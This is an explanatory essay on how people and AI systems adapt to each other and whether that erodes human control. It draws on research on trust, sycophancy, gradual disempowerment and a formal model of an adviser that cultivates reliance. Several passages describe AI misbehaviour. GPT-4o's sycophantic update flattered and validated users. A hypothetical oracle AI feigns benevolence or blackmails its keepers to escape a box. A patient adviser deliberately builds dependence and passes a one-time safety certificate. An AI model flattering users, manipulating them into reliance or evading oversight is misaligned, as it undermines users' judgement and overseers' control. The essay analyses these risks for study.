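# Mutual adaptation between humans and AI systems and the risk to human control

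## How people and AI systems adapt to each other

In co-adaptation, a person changes in response to an AI system while the system changes in response to people. A radiologist who reads scans with an AI tool every day learns when to believe it and arranges her work around it. The company that makes the tool uses records of which findings radiologists kept and which they deleted to build the next version. This creates a feedback loop, in which the output of one round becomes an input to the next, so a change can grow or die out. Some researchers worry that this loop slowly shifts human decisions toward the systems' recommendations, until the people nominally in charge do little more than confirm them.

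Researchers first studied how people adapt to machines. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed decades of work on pilots, ship crews and plant operators, whose machines mostly did not learn from them. Some people trusted the machines too much. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for example, let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Others trusted too little, like the paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers. Recommender systems, the programs that choose what a shop or a video site shows next, also adapt to people, because their makers train them on the choices of people who have already seen their recommendations. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Coevolution*, proposed a field of study devoted to this cycle. They grant that librarians, friends and television always shaped people's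 choices, but think that AI has made the influence more pervasive, persuasive, traceable, rapid and complex. They also found that most studies measured influence in one direction, and only a handful followed the whole cycle. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) reported that there was still no comprehensive understanding of the long-run effects.

### How the systems change

Chatbots adapt mainly through training on human judgements. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people first compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second model, called a preference model, which scores each answer by how highly it predicts people will rate it. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the standard formula puts the probability that a person prefers A at 1 / (1 + e^(b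 − a)). Equal scores mean 50 percent, and a lead of one point means about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make these probabilities fit people's actual choices. The assistant then writes new answers, the preference model scores them, and the developer adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its starting version.

A preference model learns which answers people approve of, and approval tracks accuracy only as far as those people can tell a good answer from one that merely looks good. In *Co-Alignment*, Li and Song (2025) also criticize the method for treating human thinking as fixed. The people whose choices train the next assistant may already have been influenced by using the current one.

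Systems also change by other routes, and one episode at OpenAI involved several of them. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that aimed to please, to the point of validating doubts and urging impulsive actions. (Sycophancy is a system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy.) Part of the cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. ChatGPT's memory, which carries details about a user from one conversation to the next, made the effect stronger, according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*. Memory and personalisation need no retraining, so a system can adapt to a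 user this way within days. Keeping the version people like is also a form of adaptation, even when no single model learns anything. OpenAI launched the update partly because users liked it in side-by-side trials, although some expert testers had found it slightly off, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

### How people change

When people adapt to an AI system, their trust in it changes first. Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust may lead to reliance, a behaviour that one can measure as the share of a person's decisions that follow the machine's advice. Trust and reliance do not always occur together. For example, an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on.

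Trust and reliance reinforce each other. People who rely on a machine see it work, trust it more and check it less often, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. People who are suspicious from the start leave the machine off, don't see what it can do and stay suspicious. Human adaptation can therefore either increase or decrease reliance, and a small initial difference can lead one operator to full automation and another to doing everything by hand.

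Skills, beliefs and working routines change more slowly. Sometimes the change is an improvement. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) examined professional Go after the program AlphaGo appeared and found that experts learned from AI, mostly in how they played the first fifty moves of a game. They learned only once they could observe the AI's reasoning as well as its moves. People can also lose an ability through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task, which is called deskilling.

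### A nurse and an advice tool

A fictional case shows how people's adaptation to AI connects with AI's adaptation to people. An emergency department gives its triage nurses a tool that suggests an urgency level for each arriving patient, from 1 (treat at once) to 5 (can wait). The nurse accepts or changes the suggestion, and the tool logs the decision. Every month the vendor retrains the tool on this log, counting accepted suggestions as right and changed ones as wrong. The log doesn't include what later happened to the patients.

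In month 1 a nurse, Anna, examines each patient and decides on an urgency level before she looks at the AI tool's suggestion. Of the tool's 400 suggestions, 60 are wrong. She catches 48 of these and changes no correct ones. In many of the errors, the tool rates older patients with vague complaints too low.

By month 2 the tool has been trained on those corrections and places such patients higher. Anna notices that the irritating mistakes have stopped. So far the loop has worked as its designers hoped.

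In month 3, she trusts the tool more and the waiting room is full, so she starts looking at the screen first. When a patient could be a 3 or a 4, she takes whichever number the tool shows. These borderline cases are logged as acceptances and used in retraining as new evidence that the tool was right, though they mostly repeat its own earlier output.

In month 5 the vendor tries two designs, one that flags the cases where the tool is unsure and one that shows a single number. Nurses work faster with the single number and change it less often, so the vendor keeps that design. Without the flags, Anna can no longer see which cases to double-check.

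By month 7, triage takes three minutes per patient instead of five, and management plans the rota around that. A full examination now puts Anna behind, so she does fewer and gets less practice with hard cases. On crowded evenings, moving a patient to a higher urgency level also means phoning round for a bed, so nurses accept low-urgency suggestions that they would have changed on a quiet morning. After being retrained on these decisions, the system tends to give a 4 to older patients with vague complaints who arrive on busy evenings.

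In month 9 the tool makes 30 errors in 400, half as many as at the start. Anna catches 10 of them, so 20 wrong levels get through, up from 12 in month 1. The tool still looks better than ever on the vendor's dashboard, because the acceptance rate has risen from 88 to 97.5 percent.

The number of mistakes that reach patients equals the tool's errors multiplied by the share that Anna misses, which rose from one in five to two in three. If she had still caught two in three, only 10 mistakes would have reached patients, and they would be safer than before. Patient safety therefore depends on whether her checking declines faster than the tool improves. A visible disaster could also reverse the loop. If a patient collapsed in the waiting room, Anna would check more for a while, and more corrections would reach the next round of training. Lee and See report that trust falls after a failure and recovers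 gradually. But a heart attack discovered a day later on another ward won't affect her checking unless someone tells her about it.

Pedreschi and colleagues describe a similar feedback loop in a simulation of predictive policing. Each day, a program sends officers to the districts with the highest predicted crime. Officers find more crime where they are, their reports feed the next prediction, and in the long run the simulated distribution of crime stops resembling the historical records. The simulation's creators also tried a correction that lowered a district's chance of further patrols as the crimes discovered there entered the data. The feedback loop therefore depends on how the designer treats data that the system helped to produce.

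### What a system favours

Rating vague complaints as level 4 on busy evenings is an example of an AI-preferred strategy, meaning a course of action that a system's outputs tend to favour, whether or not the system wants anything. Nobody at the vendor chose this pattern, but an auditor could find it by entering the same patient with different arrival times.

For systems that plan and act, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger notion, "wanting" in a functional sense. People say that a corporation wants to maximise shareholder value without implying that it is conscious, and they can speak the same way about an AI whose behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed. The triage tool hardly meets this standard, but it and its users still adapt to each other. In the experiments in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*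 (2023), people and algorithms adapted to each other in games, and changing only the algorithm's learning strategy could determine which of a wide range of theoretically predicted outcomes they reached.

### Oversight and control

Human oversight means checking an AI system's outputs or actions and stepping in when they are wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, stress that it has to be deliberate and done by people who are assigned to it and trained for it. To intervene, an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise that something is wrong and the power to change it. In month 9 Anna still has that power, but she has lost much of the understanding. The European Union's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues in connection with the Act that a person who merely rubber-stamps outputs provides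 no meaningful oversight. Gaube and colleagues also separate real-time oversight, in which people correct single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people track performance over weeks and can order a redesign. In the fictional hospital, Anna is the only overseer, and nobody has the job of comparing month 9 with month 1.

Human control is an ability: that of people to make outcomes follow their own considered aims, including by stopping or reversing an AI system. Chin and colleagues offer the fullest account of what having it involves. To be in control, on their definition, is to be able to set goals that one could plausibly reach and then to reach them reliably. Goals that would come about anyway do not count, so nobody controls the sunrise. They name four requirements:

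- The person or group can set goals and revise them.
- It has a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening.
- It has enough capacity to cope with what its surroundings throw at it, which cyberneticists call requisite variety.
- The goals of the parts fit the goals of the whole.

By month 9 the hospital still meets the first requirement, since it can decide that the sickest patients go first. But its sensing is poor because the log doesn't record outcomes, and three minutes per patient leaves little capacity. The tool's training target, acceptance by nurses, has also moved away from the hospital's aim. On this account the hospital has lost some control over triage, even though no machine has taken control and the hospital could switch the tool off tomorrow.

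The definition is so broad that even a broken thermostat counts as some loss of control, and the paper accepts that such losses have long existed. It therefore asks that any claim about loss of control specify who has lost it and at what level. For example, a delivery company controls whether parcels arrive, but not how each driver takes a corner. This is a sound requirement, and it shows that the phrase "losing control to AI" means little unless both details are given.

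Arguments about co-adaptation often confuse four conditions that these definitions distinguish. Being influenced means only that the system changed what a person noticed, believed or chose. The Go players were influenced and played better as a result. But influence can be hard for the person to notice. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that an operator can keep responsibility for the final decision while the system shifts their attention and confidence in ways that shape their judgement.

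Deferring to an AI system means following its advice instead of one's own judgement. This is sensible when the system is better at the task. It becomes automation bias when a person accepts the system's output without enough checking, even though contrary evidence is available.

Losing a skill may do no harm. Few people can light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but Chin and colleagues observe that matches have made people better at lighting fires. Anna's case is more worrying because she is losing the skill she uses to catch the tool's mistakes.

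People can lose control without any of this. If the hospital removed the button for changing a suggestion, Anna could keep her skill and her doubts and still be unable to help the patient. She would lack the power to reject, which is a person's ability to refuse or correct an AI suggestion in practice, not only in law or in the interface.

### Three views of where the loop leads

One view is that mutual adaptation erodes human control. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) responds to the objection that people will adjust to AI agents as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent carries out a plan of many steps that the user must follow and authorise as it runs. A second view is that people keep the power to reject and correct AI systems, since they notice failures, withdraw trust and sometimes refuse even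 good advice, as the paper mill operators did. A third view is that mutual adaptation is unavoidable or even desirable, and that designers can keep it within limits. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) calls for research to help people understand, criticise and adapt to AI, as well as to fit AI to people. Li and Song add a training penalty that applies once either partner moves more than a set distance from its starting behaviour, though they have tried it only with simulated humans in short tasks.

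These views differ on questions that evidence can address. One is whether people's decisions move toward what the AI favours, including when it is wrong. Others are whether systems that learn from approval come to encourage deference, and whether people can still reject bad advice after long use. It is also unclear whether many small changes like Anna's add up to gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that humanity could lose influence over its institutions step by step, without a sudden takeover. The practical question is which safeguards keep human correction effective, and whether a change as modest as adding patient outcomes to the triage log would be enough.

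## The view that mutual adaptation erodes human control

The worry that people could lose control simply by taking an AI's advice predates chatbots. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, examined "oracle" AI, a system that can only answer questions. An oracle has no robot arms, bank account or network access, so it can affect the world only when a person acts on its answers. AI safety researchers call this approach boxing. Its weak point is the person who reads the answers. A capable enough oracle might gain more freedom by feigning benevolence, bribing or blackmailing its keepers, or giving answers that subtly steer events toward its release.

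People who think that ordinary mutual adaptation erodes control agree with that story about the weak point, but their argument doesn't require a highly capable, scheming machine. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described this risk to an audience of bankers in July 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025). Besides misuse by an enemy and machines that resist being switched off, he feared that models might "accidentally take over the world". In this scenario, nobody means any harm, but people come to rely on systems they can't understand, and society drifts in a direction no one chose.

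### The argument

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Each time a person defers to the system, deferring is a reasonable choice.
2. Deferring once makes the person likelier to defer again.
3. Training rewards the system when people follow or like its advice, so the system changes in ways that bring more deference.
4. No single step looks like a loss, so nothing prompts anyone to stop.
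5. Reliance therefore grows until people can no longer make outcomes follow their own aims.

People who argue that each act of deference is reasonable accept that the AI's advice is good, so pointing to the quality of the advice does not answer their argument. At the Federal Reserve conference, Altman used chess as an example. For a while after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a human choosing among a machine's suggested moves played better than either did alone. Then the programs improved, and the human partner only made the play worse. A president or a chief executive could end up in the same position, and handing decisions to the AI "might be the right decision in any individual case". A manager who follows an AI forecast benefits today. If following it leaves her a little less inclined to check, or a little worse at forecasting, the harm comes later, and she overlooks it as long as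 she weighs one decision at a time.

Deference to an AI can reinforce itself through habit. The mathematician Adam Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives the example of driving directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking, and a year later she follows the route turn by turn and couldn't reconstruct it alone, though her goals haven't changed. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes a second way this can happen, through lost practice. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts that an AI drafted, instead of drafting them, may lose the feel for what a contract strategically leaves out. Lost skill is harder to reverse than habit. The driver can start planning her own routes tomorrow, even if she plans them badly, but the lawyer would have to draft many contracts to recover his judgement.

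Without the premise about training, the argument would describe ordinary complacency, such as that of the Royal Majesty's crew, whose trust did not change their navigation system. The fictional triage tool does change with each round of acceptances. It can come to encourage deference even if nobody at the vendor wants that, as long as versions that people accept do better in training or in the market than versions that make people stop and think.

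The premise that no step looks like a loss is the hardest to test, since it concerns what people fail to notice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for exchanges that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They argue that one such exchange may seem innocuous and yet compound with others, because someone who acts on a distorted belief must then live with circumstances the distortion helped create. But they could examine only single conversations, so they did not measure this compounding. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users did notice a loss, but only after they had sent personal messages that Claude drafted, which they regretted with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

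The four premises don't establish the conclusion, even if they are all true. Reliance could level off at a harmless 20 percent, or a person could follow advice nearly all the time and lose nothing that matters. Sharma and colleagues stress that deference is not in itself disempowering, since children defer to their parents and adults sometimes hand authority to others on purpose. Anyone who holds the erosion view has to say how far reliance will rise and what a person loses as it does. Oberman answers both questions exactly for a simplified model of an adviser and a person.

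### Reliance as something the adviser can move

The model follows one person and one adviser through a series of rounds. In each round the adviser sends a message and the person acts. Reliance, written ε (epsilon), is the probability that the person does what the message directs. With the remaining probability, 1 − ε, the person does what they would have done anyway. If x is the state of the person's task and t is the number of the round, then

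x(t+1) ~ (1 − ε(t)) · T₀ + ε(t) · D(m)

T₀ is the distribution of outcomes when the person acts on their own, and D(m) is the distribution when they obey message m. The symbol ~ means that the next state is drawn at random from this mixture. The adviser has no effect on the world when ε = 0, but when ε = 1 the person always obeys, so the adviser in effect acts on the world directly.

Reliance itself changes from round to round:

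ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε(t) + η(1 − ε(t))

Here δ (delta) is the share of existing reliance that fades in a round, and η (eta) is how strongly the latest message builds new reliance. A flattering or engaging message has a high η, while a plain answer has an η of zero. The factor 1 − ε(t) is how much further reliance can grow, so a message adds little to the reliance of someone who already follows nearly everything.

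Suppose a person follows a fifth of the advice (ε = 0.20) and receives a message with η = 0.01. If nothing fades, reliance rises to 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.208. If 5 percent of reliance fades in each round (δ = 0.05), it falls to 0.198 despite the message. If the adviser kept sending such messages indefinitely, reliance would approach η/(η + δ), which is complete reliance with no fading and one sixth with 5 percent fading.

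How much a message builds reliance is separate from what it recommends. A navigation assistant can flatter a driver while recommending the route she had already planned. The message doesn't change her behaviour that day, but it makes her more likely to follow the next recommendation. A reviewer looking for advice that changes people's behaviour would find nothing wrong with this message.

### What a person can still guarantee

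Oberman defines a person's power as what they can guarantee whatever the adviser says. It is calculated by imagining a game for each goal the person might have. The person chooses the best plan for the rounds in which they act on their own, and the adviser then sends the messages that damage the goal most. What the person still achieves is the guaranteed value for that goal, and their power is the set of these values across all goals. This avoids a dispute about earlier theorems on power-seeking AI, which required an assumption about how likely various goals are.

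To illustrate the definition, suppose that in every round a person can do a hard task worth 1 to her or an easy one worth 0. Alone she always does the hard task, but the adviser always recommends the easy one. If she follows advice with probability ε, she can secure an average of 1 − ε per round, so at a reliance of ε = 0.3 she has lost 30 percent of what she could secure alone.

The general theorem is that more reliance never raises any of these guarantees, provided the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done unaided, a condition Oberman calls echo. An adviser with more influence can then always imitate one with less by telling the person to do what she was already going to do, so extra influence gives a hostile adviser more options and takes none away. Without echo, the theorem can fail. An adviser that could only say "do the easy task", but was better off when the person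 did the hard one, would be worse off with more influence. The condition is realistic for a chatbot that can produce any text.

Now suppose the adviser is kind and always recommends the hard task. The person gets the full value of 1 in every round, as she did alone. Her guarantee is still only 1 − ε, because the adviser could change its recommendations and she would follow them at the same rate. Oberman connects this to the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, which holds that a person is not free if her good treatment depends on someone else's goodwill.

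Many people would find that too strict. A patient who relies on a good surgeon also depends on goodwill, and few would say that she has been harmed. Oberman partly allows for this. Besides the guarantee, he computes an overall loss that gives credit for the adviser's real help, and this loss is zero for the kind adviser. The overall loss measures how well the person is doing, while the guarantee measures whether she could do well against the adviser's influence. Human control is closer to the guarantee because it is an ability. On this view, a record of good results does not show that people are still in control.

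### When building reliance pays

In the model, an adviser would try to raise reliance to gain approval. Each round, it chooses between two kinds of message. It can *answer*, which earns the most immediate approval and builds no reliance, or *cultivate*, which builds reliance at strength η but is slightly less useful and so reduces approval in that round by an amount c. Approval also includes a term αε, where α (alpha) is how much approval each unit of reliance adds. This term is included because a user who already relies on the adviser second-guesses the same answer less and rates it higher.

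Cultivating is therefore an investment, with a price now and a return in every later round. Whether it pays depends on patience, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round's approval relative to this round's. An adviser with γ near 0 cares only about the present message, while one with γ near 1 counts the distant future almost fully. Oberman proves that cultivation begins to pay only above the threshold

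γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

If patience is at or below γ*, the best policy is always to answer. If patience is above γ* and reliance doesn't fade, the best policy is to cultivate until reliance reaches a certain level and to answer from then on.

His worked example sets α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and δ = 0. A cultivating message lowers approval by 0.1. If the recipient has no reliance, the message also raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. The threshold is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909.

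Now let γ = 0.95. One unit of approval in every future round is then worth 0.95/(1 − 0.95) = 19 units today, so the first cultivating message gains the adviser 0.01 × 19 = 0.19 units and loses it 0.1. As reliance ε grows, it has less room to increase, and the gain shrinks to 0.19 × (1 − ε). The gain no longer makes up for the loss once ε reaches about 0.47, which takes 64 cultivating rounds starting from zero. The adviser then gives only plain, maximally helpful answers, and someone who inspected its behaviour at that point would find nothing to object to. But the person now follows nearly half of its advice, and her guaranteed value in the two-task example has fallen from 1 to about 0.53 per round.

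The stopping point depends heavily on patience. The same formulas, with everything but γ unchanged, give these values:

| Patience γ | Rough planning horizon in rounds | Reliance at which cultivation stops | Cultivating rounds, starting from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | never starts | 0 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.47 | 64 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.90 | 229 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 459 |

With the same rewards, an adviser thus behaves impeccably over a short horizon and takes over almost completely over a long one. Oberman concludes that safety testers, who mostly probe an AI system's disposition, should pay equal attention to how long its memory lasts and how long people will use it. "The dangerous capability is not intelligence; it is persistence," he writes. That seems right within the model, where the adviser doesn't need to be especially intelligent. In practice, intelligence probably matters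 too, since a more capable system could build more reliance with each message (a higher η), which lowers the threshold.

If some reliance fades each round, a sufficiently patient adviser may never stop cultivating it. In one case that Oberman computed, with η = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the adviser cultivates reliance forever, and reliance settles at two thirds.

### Why a single check at launch fails

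Suppose a regulator tests the adviser before release and certifies that no message can shift the person's behaviour by more than her current reliance, ε, allows. On launch day she ignores the adviser, so ε is zero and the certificate looks excellent. But every later message will also pass the test, however much she comes to rely on the adviser, because a message can affect her behaviour only through the share of decisions in which she follows advice. The test doesn't measure how much that share is growing.

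Meanwhile reliance climbs to 0.47, or to 0.99 with a more patient adviser. Oberman proves that reliance at launch alone cannot give a useful limit on the eventual loss. For any limit short of losing everything, a patient enough adviser will cause a greater loss.

This result concerns certificates and does not imply that the loss is large in every deployment. It also does not cover a regulator who measures reliance again every month and steps in when it rises, because Oberman leaves such adaptive checks out of the analysis. In the fictional hospital, the rising acceptance rate would have given such a regulator a reason to look more closely.

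### Caps, resets and past steering

Two other safeguards work better in the model because the conversation can't change them. One keeps reliance below a fixed level. A hospital could approximate this by having nurses rate every second patient before the tool shows its number, so that they make at least half of the decisions themselves. The other resets reliance to its starting level after a set number of rounds, for example by wiping the assistant's memory.

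A cap limits how much of the guarantee a person can lose from any point onward. In general the loss is at most the cap divided by (1 − γ)², which is a weak limit for a patient evaluator (γ close to 1). With γ = 0.95 and at most 1 unit of value per round, a person's whole future is worth at most 20 units. A cap of 1 percent then limits the loss to 4 units, but a cap of 5 percent allows a loss of all 20 and so gives no protection. The general limit is so loose because it has to cover tasks where one bad step spoils everything after it. In the simple choice between a hard and an easy task, nothing carries over between rounds, so a 5 percent cap limits the loss to 5 percent.

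The adviser still has an incentive to seek influence under the cap. As long as the cap allows even one message that cultivates reliance, a patient adviser gains by building reliance up to the permitted level. It is also unclear who would enforce the cap, since, as Oberman points out, an institution that enforces one consists of people who use AI themselves.

A reset removes the incentive to cultivate because it cuts off the later gains before they exceed the initial loss. In the worked example, the critical length is about 15.6 rounds. In a 15-round session, a cultivating message in the first round produces gains over the 14 later rounds that total about 0.097 after discounting. That is just under the initial loss of 0.1, so the best adviser never cultivates. In a 16-round session, the gains total about 0.102, so the best adviser does cultivate. No real product will have a boundary this sharp,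 but the example shows that a modest extension of memory could turn an adviser that only answers into one that builds dependence, with no change to its training rewards.

Unlike a cap, a reset does not limit how far reliance can grow within a session. An adviser that cultivated reliance anyway, perhaps because it was poorly trained, could raise it from zero to about 13 percent in a 15-round session, and much higher if its messages were more persuasive. Wiping the assistant's memory also does not change the person's habits, so she may start each new session as trusting as she ended the last. A reset would still help if the system's training counted only the approval within one session, because the system would then not be rewarded for approval in later sessions. Both safeguards have drawbacks, since a cap limits good influence along with bad and an assistant without memory is less useful.

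Neither safeguard undoes harm the advice has already caused. Oberman shows this for the cap using a world with a good state and a permanent bad state, and an adviser that always pushes toward the bad one. With a cap of 5 percent, the person is more likely than not to be in the bad state after 14 rounds, and after 90 rounds her chance of having avoided it is about 1 percent. The cap does limit the damage if one counts from the first day and gives later losses less weight, to about 9.7 of a possible 20 units when γ = 0.95. But it does so by delaying the harm, which is still permanent when it comes. A reset doesn't reverse past harm either. Someone who sold a family business on an assistant's recommendation doesn't get it back when the assistant's memory of her is erased, or when a new rule makes her decide half of such questions alone.

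### How far the model supports the view

The incentive to cultivate depends entirely on α, the extra approval that comes from reliance. If α is zero, no amount of patience makes cultivation worthwhile. Oberman assumes that α is positive and does not measure it. Sharma and colleagues found that interactions with more potential to disempower received higher approval, but this does not directly show that users who already rely on the assistant rate the same answer higher than users who don't, as the model requires. The opposite is conceivable, since experienced users might become more demanding. An experiment could test this by showing identical answers to new and long-standing users.

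The immediate approval lost by cultivating, c, is just as uncertain, and an error here would make things worse. Oberman assumes that messages that build dependence please people slightly less at the time. If flattery pleases them at once, c is zero or negative. The threshold then disappears, and even an adviser with no patience will cultivate, because it gets more approval for the current message.

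If an adviser does have to give something up to cultivate reliance, the model offers some support to those who doubt the erosion view. An adviser whose patience is below the threshold always answers, and any reliance the person began with fades. At 5 percent fading per round, it halves in about 14 rounds. Fading also raises the threshold. In the worked example with γ = 0.95, fading of just under 5 percent per round makes cultivation unprofitable, and at 10 percent no adviser is patient enough to profit from it. The speed at which people's reliance fades without encouragement therefore matters as much as anything about the machine.

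It is also unclear how far real systems are optimized for long-term approval. Training usually compares single answers and does not reward an answer for approval it brings months later, so a system trained this way is closer to the impatient adviser. A company can still create a long-term incentive by keeping the versions whose users return most often over several months.

In the model, however, a person with an impatient adviser gradually stops following the advice, even though every answer is the most helpful one possible. This is odd, because real people who get good answers tend to rely on them more, as Lee and See found with other machines. Oberman gives plain answers an η of zero and lets reliance depend only on how messages cultivate it, which leaves out the most common reason people rely on anything, namely that it works. He does this on purpose, to obtain guarantees that hold whatever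 the advice is worth, but as a result the model cannot be used to distinguish a person whom an assistant has flattered into dependence from one who has correctly learned that the assistant is good.

In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) simulated 400 people who repeatedly faced a task and could solve it alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or check it. Their trust in the AI depended on results, and it followed the AI's quality to a considerable degree. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust ended at 0.90 for a good AI on easy tasks and at 0.50 for a poor AI on hard ones. Task difficulty and AI quality mainly determined how often people wrongly relied on the AI. This counts against the idea that reliance grows regardless of the quality of the advice.

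Other results in the same simulation support the erosion view. People found out whether an answer was right only by checking it, and unchecked use gave them a more favourable impression. With a good AI and hard tasks, they used their own judgement in only about 4.5 percent of the cases where it would have served them better. Checking collapsed when seeing colleagues accept answers unchecked made doing the same more attractive. With a poor AI and hard tasks, the share of checked answers fell from 29 percent to 0.2 percent as colleagues' influence grew. The decline was smooth, which Biswas expects to make it harder to notice in practice. This fits the premise that no single step looks like a loss, although the result comes from a simulation.

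The central claim of the erosion view is that adaptation by people and adaptation by AI reinforce each other. So far, each of these models supports only one side of that claim, because each includes only one kind of adaptation. In Oberman's model, the adviser plans around the person, but the person doesn't learn from results. In Biswas's model, people learn, but the AI's quality never changes.

People can also use advice without obeying it. A driver who hears an unexpected recommendation may infer that there is traffic ahead and take a third route the assistant didn't mention. In Oberman's main results, she can only follow the recommendation or act as if she hadn't heard it. He shows that a person who can draw her own conclusions from the advice can guarantee at least as much as one who can't, so the model overstates her loss. It is an open question whether her guarantee still shrinks steadily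 as reliance grows. At full reliance the difference disappears, because she never acts on her own conclusions.

Loss of skill would make matters worse than the model predicts. Oberman assumes that the person can always fall back on the ability she had at the start. According to the World Economic Forum article, that ability declines with each task people hand over, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that the act of overseeing AI wears down the capacities that oversight requires. A reset would then return decisions to a driver who has forgotten the roads. Oberman acknowledges that neither of his safeguards addresses the loss of skill, and that it would happen even if the adviser had no incentive to cause it.

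Oberman also keeps the person's wants fixed. An adviser might gradually bring someone to prefer the easy task, who would then choose it freely and feel no loss. The political theorist Steven Lukes regarded this shaping of wants as a form of power that typically leaves the person with no complaint. It is hard to measure because people also change their aims for good reasons, such as learning that a plan would hurt a friend, and Oberman leaves it for future work. His model also covers only a single relationship, although he presents it as an explicit version of the loop behind gradual disempowerment, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025 for society as a whole.

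The model's most consequential simplification is that the person never decides how much to rely on the adviser. Messages raise ε, disuse lets it fall back, and after a bad recommendation she is exactly as likely to follow the next one. She can't compare two assistants, ask a friend or cancel her subscription. This may be a fair description of people who stop checking because they no longer notice that they are deferring. But opponents of the erosion view think people do withdraw their trust after bad experiences, and the model excludes that possibility by assumption.

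## The view that people keep the power to reject and correct

People who expect human control to survive mutual adaptation start from the fact that an AI system's advice changes nothing until somebody acts on it. A doctor can decline to prescribe the drug a tool recommends, and a driver can decline to take the route it suggests. People can also lose trust in a system, switch to a competitor or take back a task, all of which Oberman's model leaves out. Acting together, people can change the rules under which a system runs or refuse an AI project altogether. All of these responses limit reliance on AI, so the feedback loop may settle at a level of reliance people are happy with.

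Holders of this view also deny that growing agreement with AI is a sign of lost control, since people who get better advice should agree with it more. In the fictional hospital, Anna's acceptance rate rose from 88 to 97.5 percent in nine months, while the share of correct suggestions rose from 85 to 92.5 percent. A nurse who judged every case perfectly would have accepted only the correct suggestions, so a rise of 7.5 points would have been healthy. Anna accepted 3 points more than the perfect nurse in month 1 and 5 points more in month 9. The acceptance rate alone can't distinguish learning from neglect, so somebody also has to count how many of the wrong suggestions people reject.

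### Turning away from machines that err

The best-known evidence that people abandon faulty machines comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which predates chatbots. It reports five experiments in which people could tie their pay to the forecasts of a statistical model or of a human. In one, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and used application data, such as test scores and work experience, to forecast how real past students had ranked in their class. Some first made 15 practice forecasts, some watched the model make 15, some did both and some did neither. Those who practised or watched learned the true result each time. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would set their pay for ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

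Betting on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on their own forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model perform chose it less often than people who had not. The same happened when 1,036 people online ranked American states by airline passengers, a task in which humans made nearly twice the model's error. Across the five experiments, 741 people saw forecasts from both the model and a human, and 83 percent of them saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to bet on it. The researchers call this reluctance to use a superior algorithm "algorithm aversion."

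People forgave the human's mistakes more easily than the model's, even though the human's were larger. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing the human's lowered confidence in the human in only one. People with no experience of the airline task expected the model to get about 30 of the 50 ranks exactly right, but it got 6, so some of their later disappointment was a sensible correction of inflated expectations.

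These results show that people are willing to refuse a machine, and that reliance can fall as well as rise. They are weaker evidence that people keep control, because the participants wanted to earn money and many refused the forecaster that would have earned them more. Errors were also unusually easy to see, because participants saw the true answer after each practice forecast. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors stay hidden, as the errors in a chatbot's career advice often do.

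Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) later reported in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, and pointed to the many people who already let software choose their films, dates and investments. This is compatible with the 2015 experiments, in which people who had not yet seen the model perform were more confident in it than in the human, and aversion set in after they saw it err.

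Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, concluded from three experiments that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. This finding is useful to a company whose staff are reluctant to use an accurate tool. But it also means that a correction button could increase reliance on a tool whether or not people's corrections improve the result.

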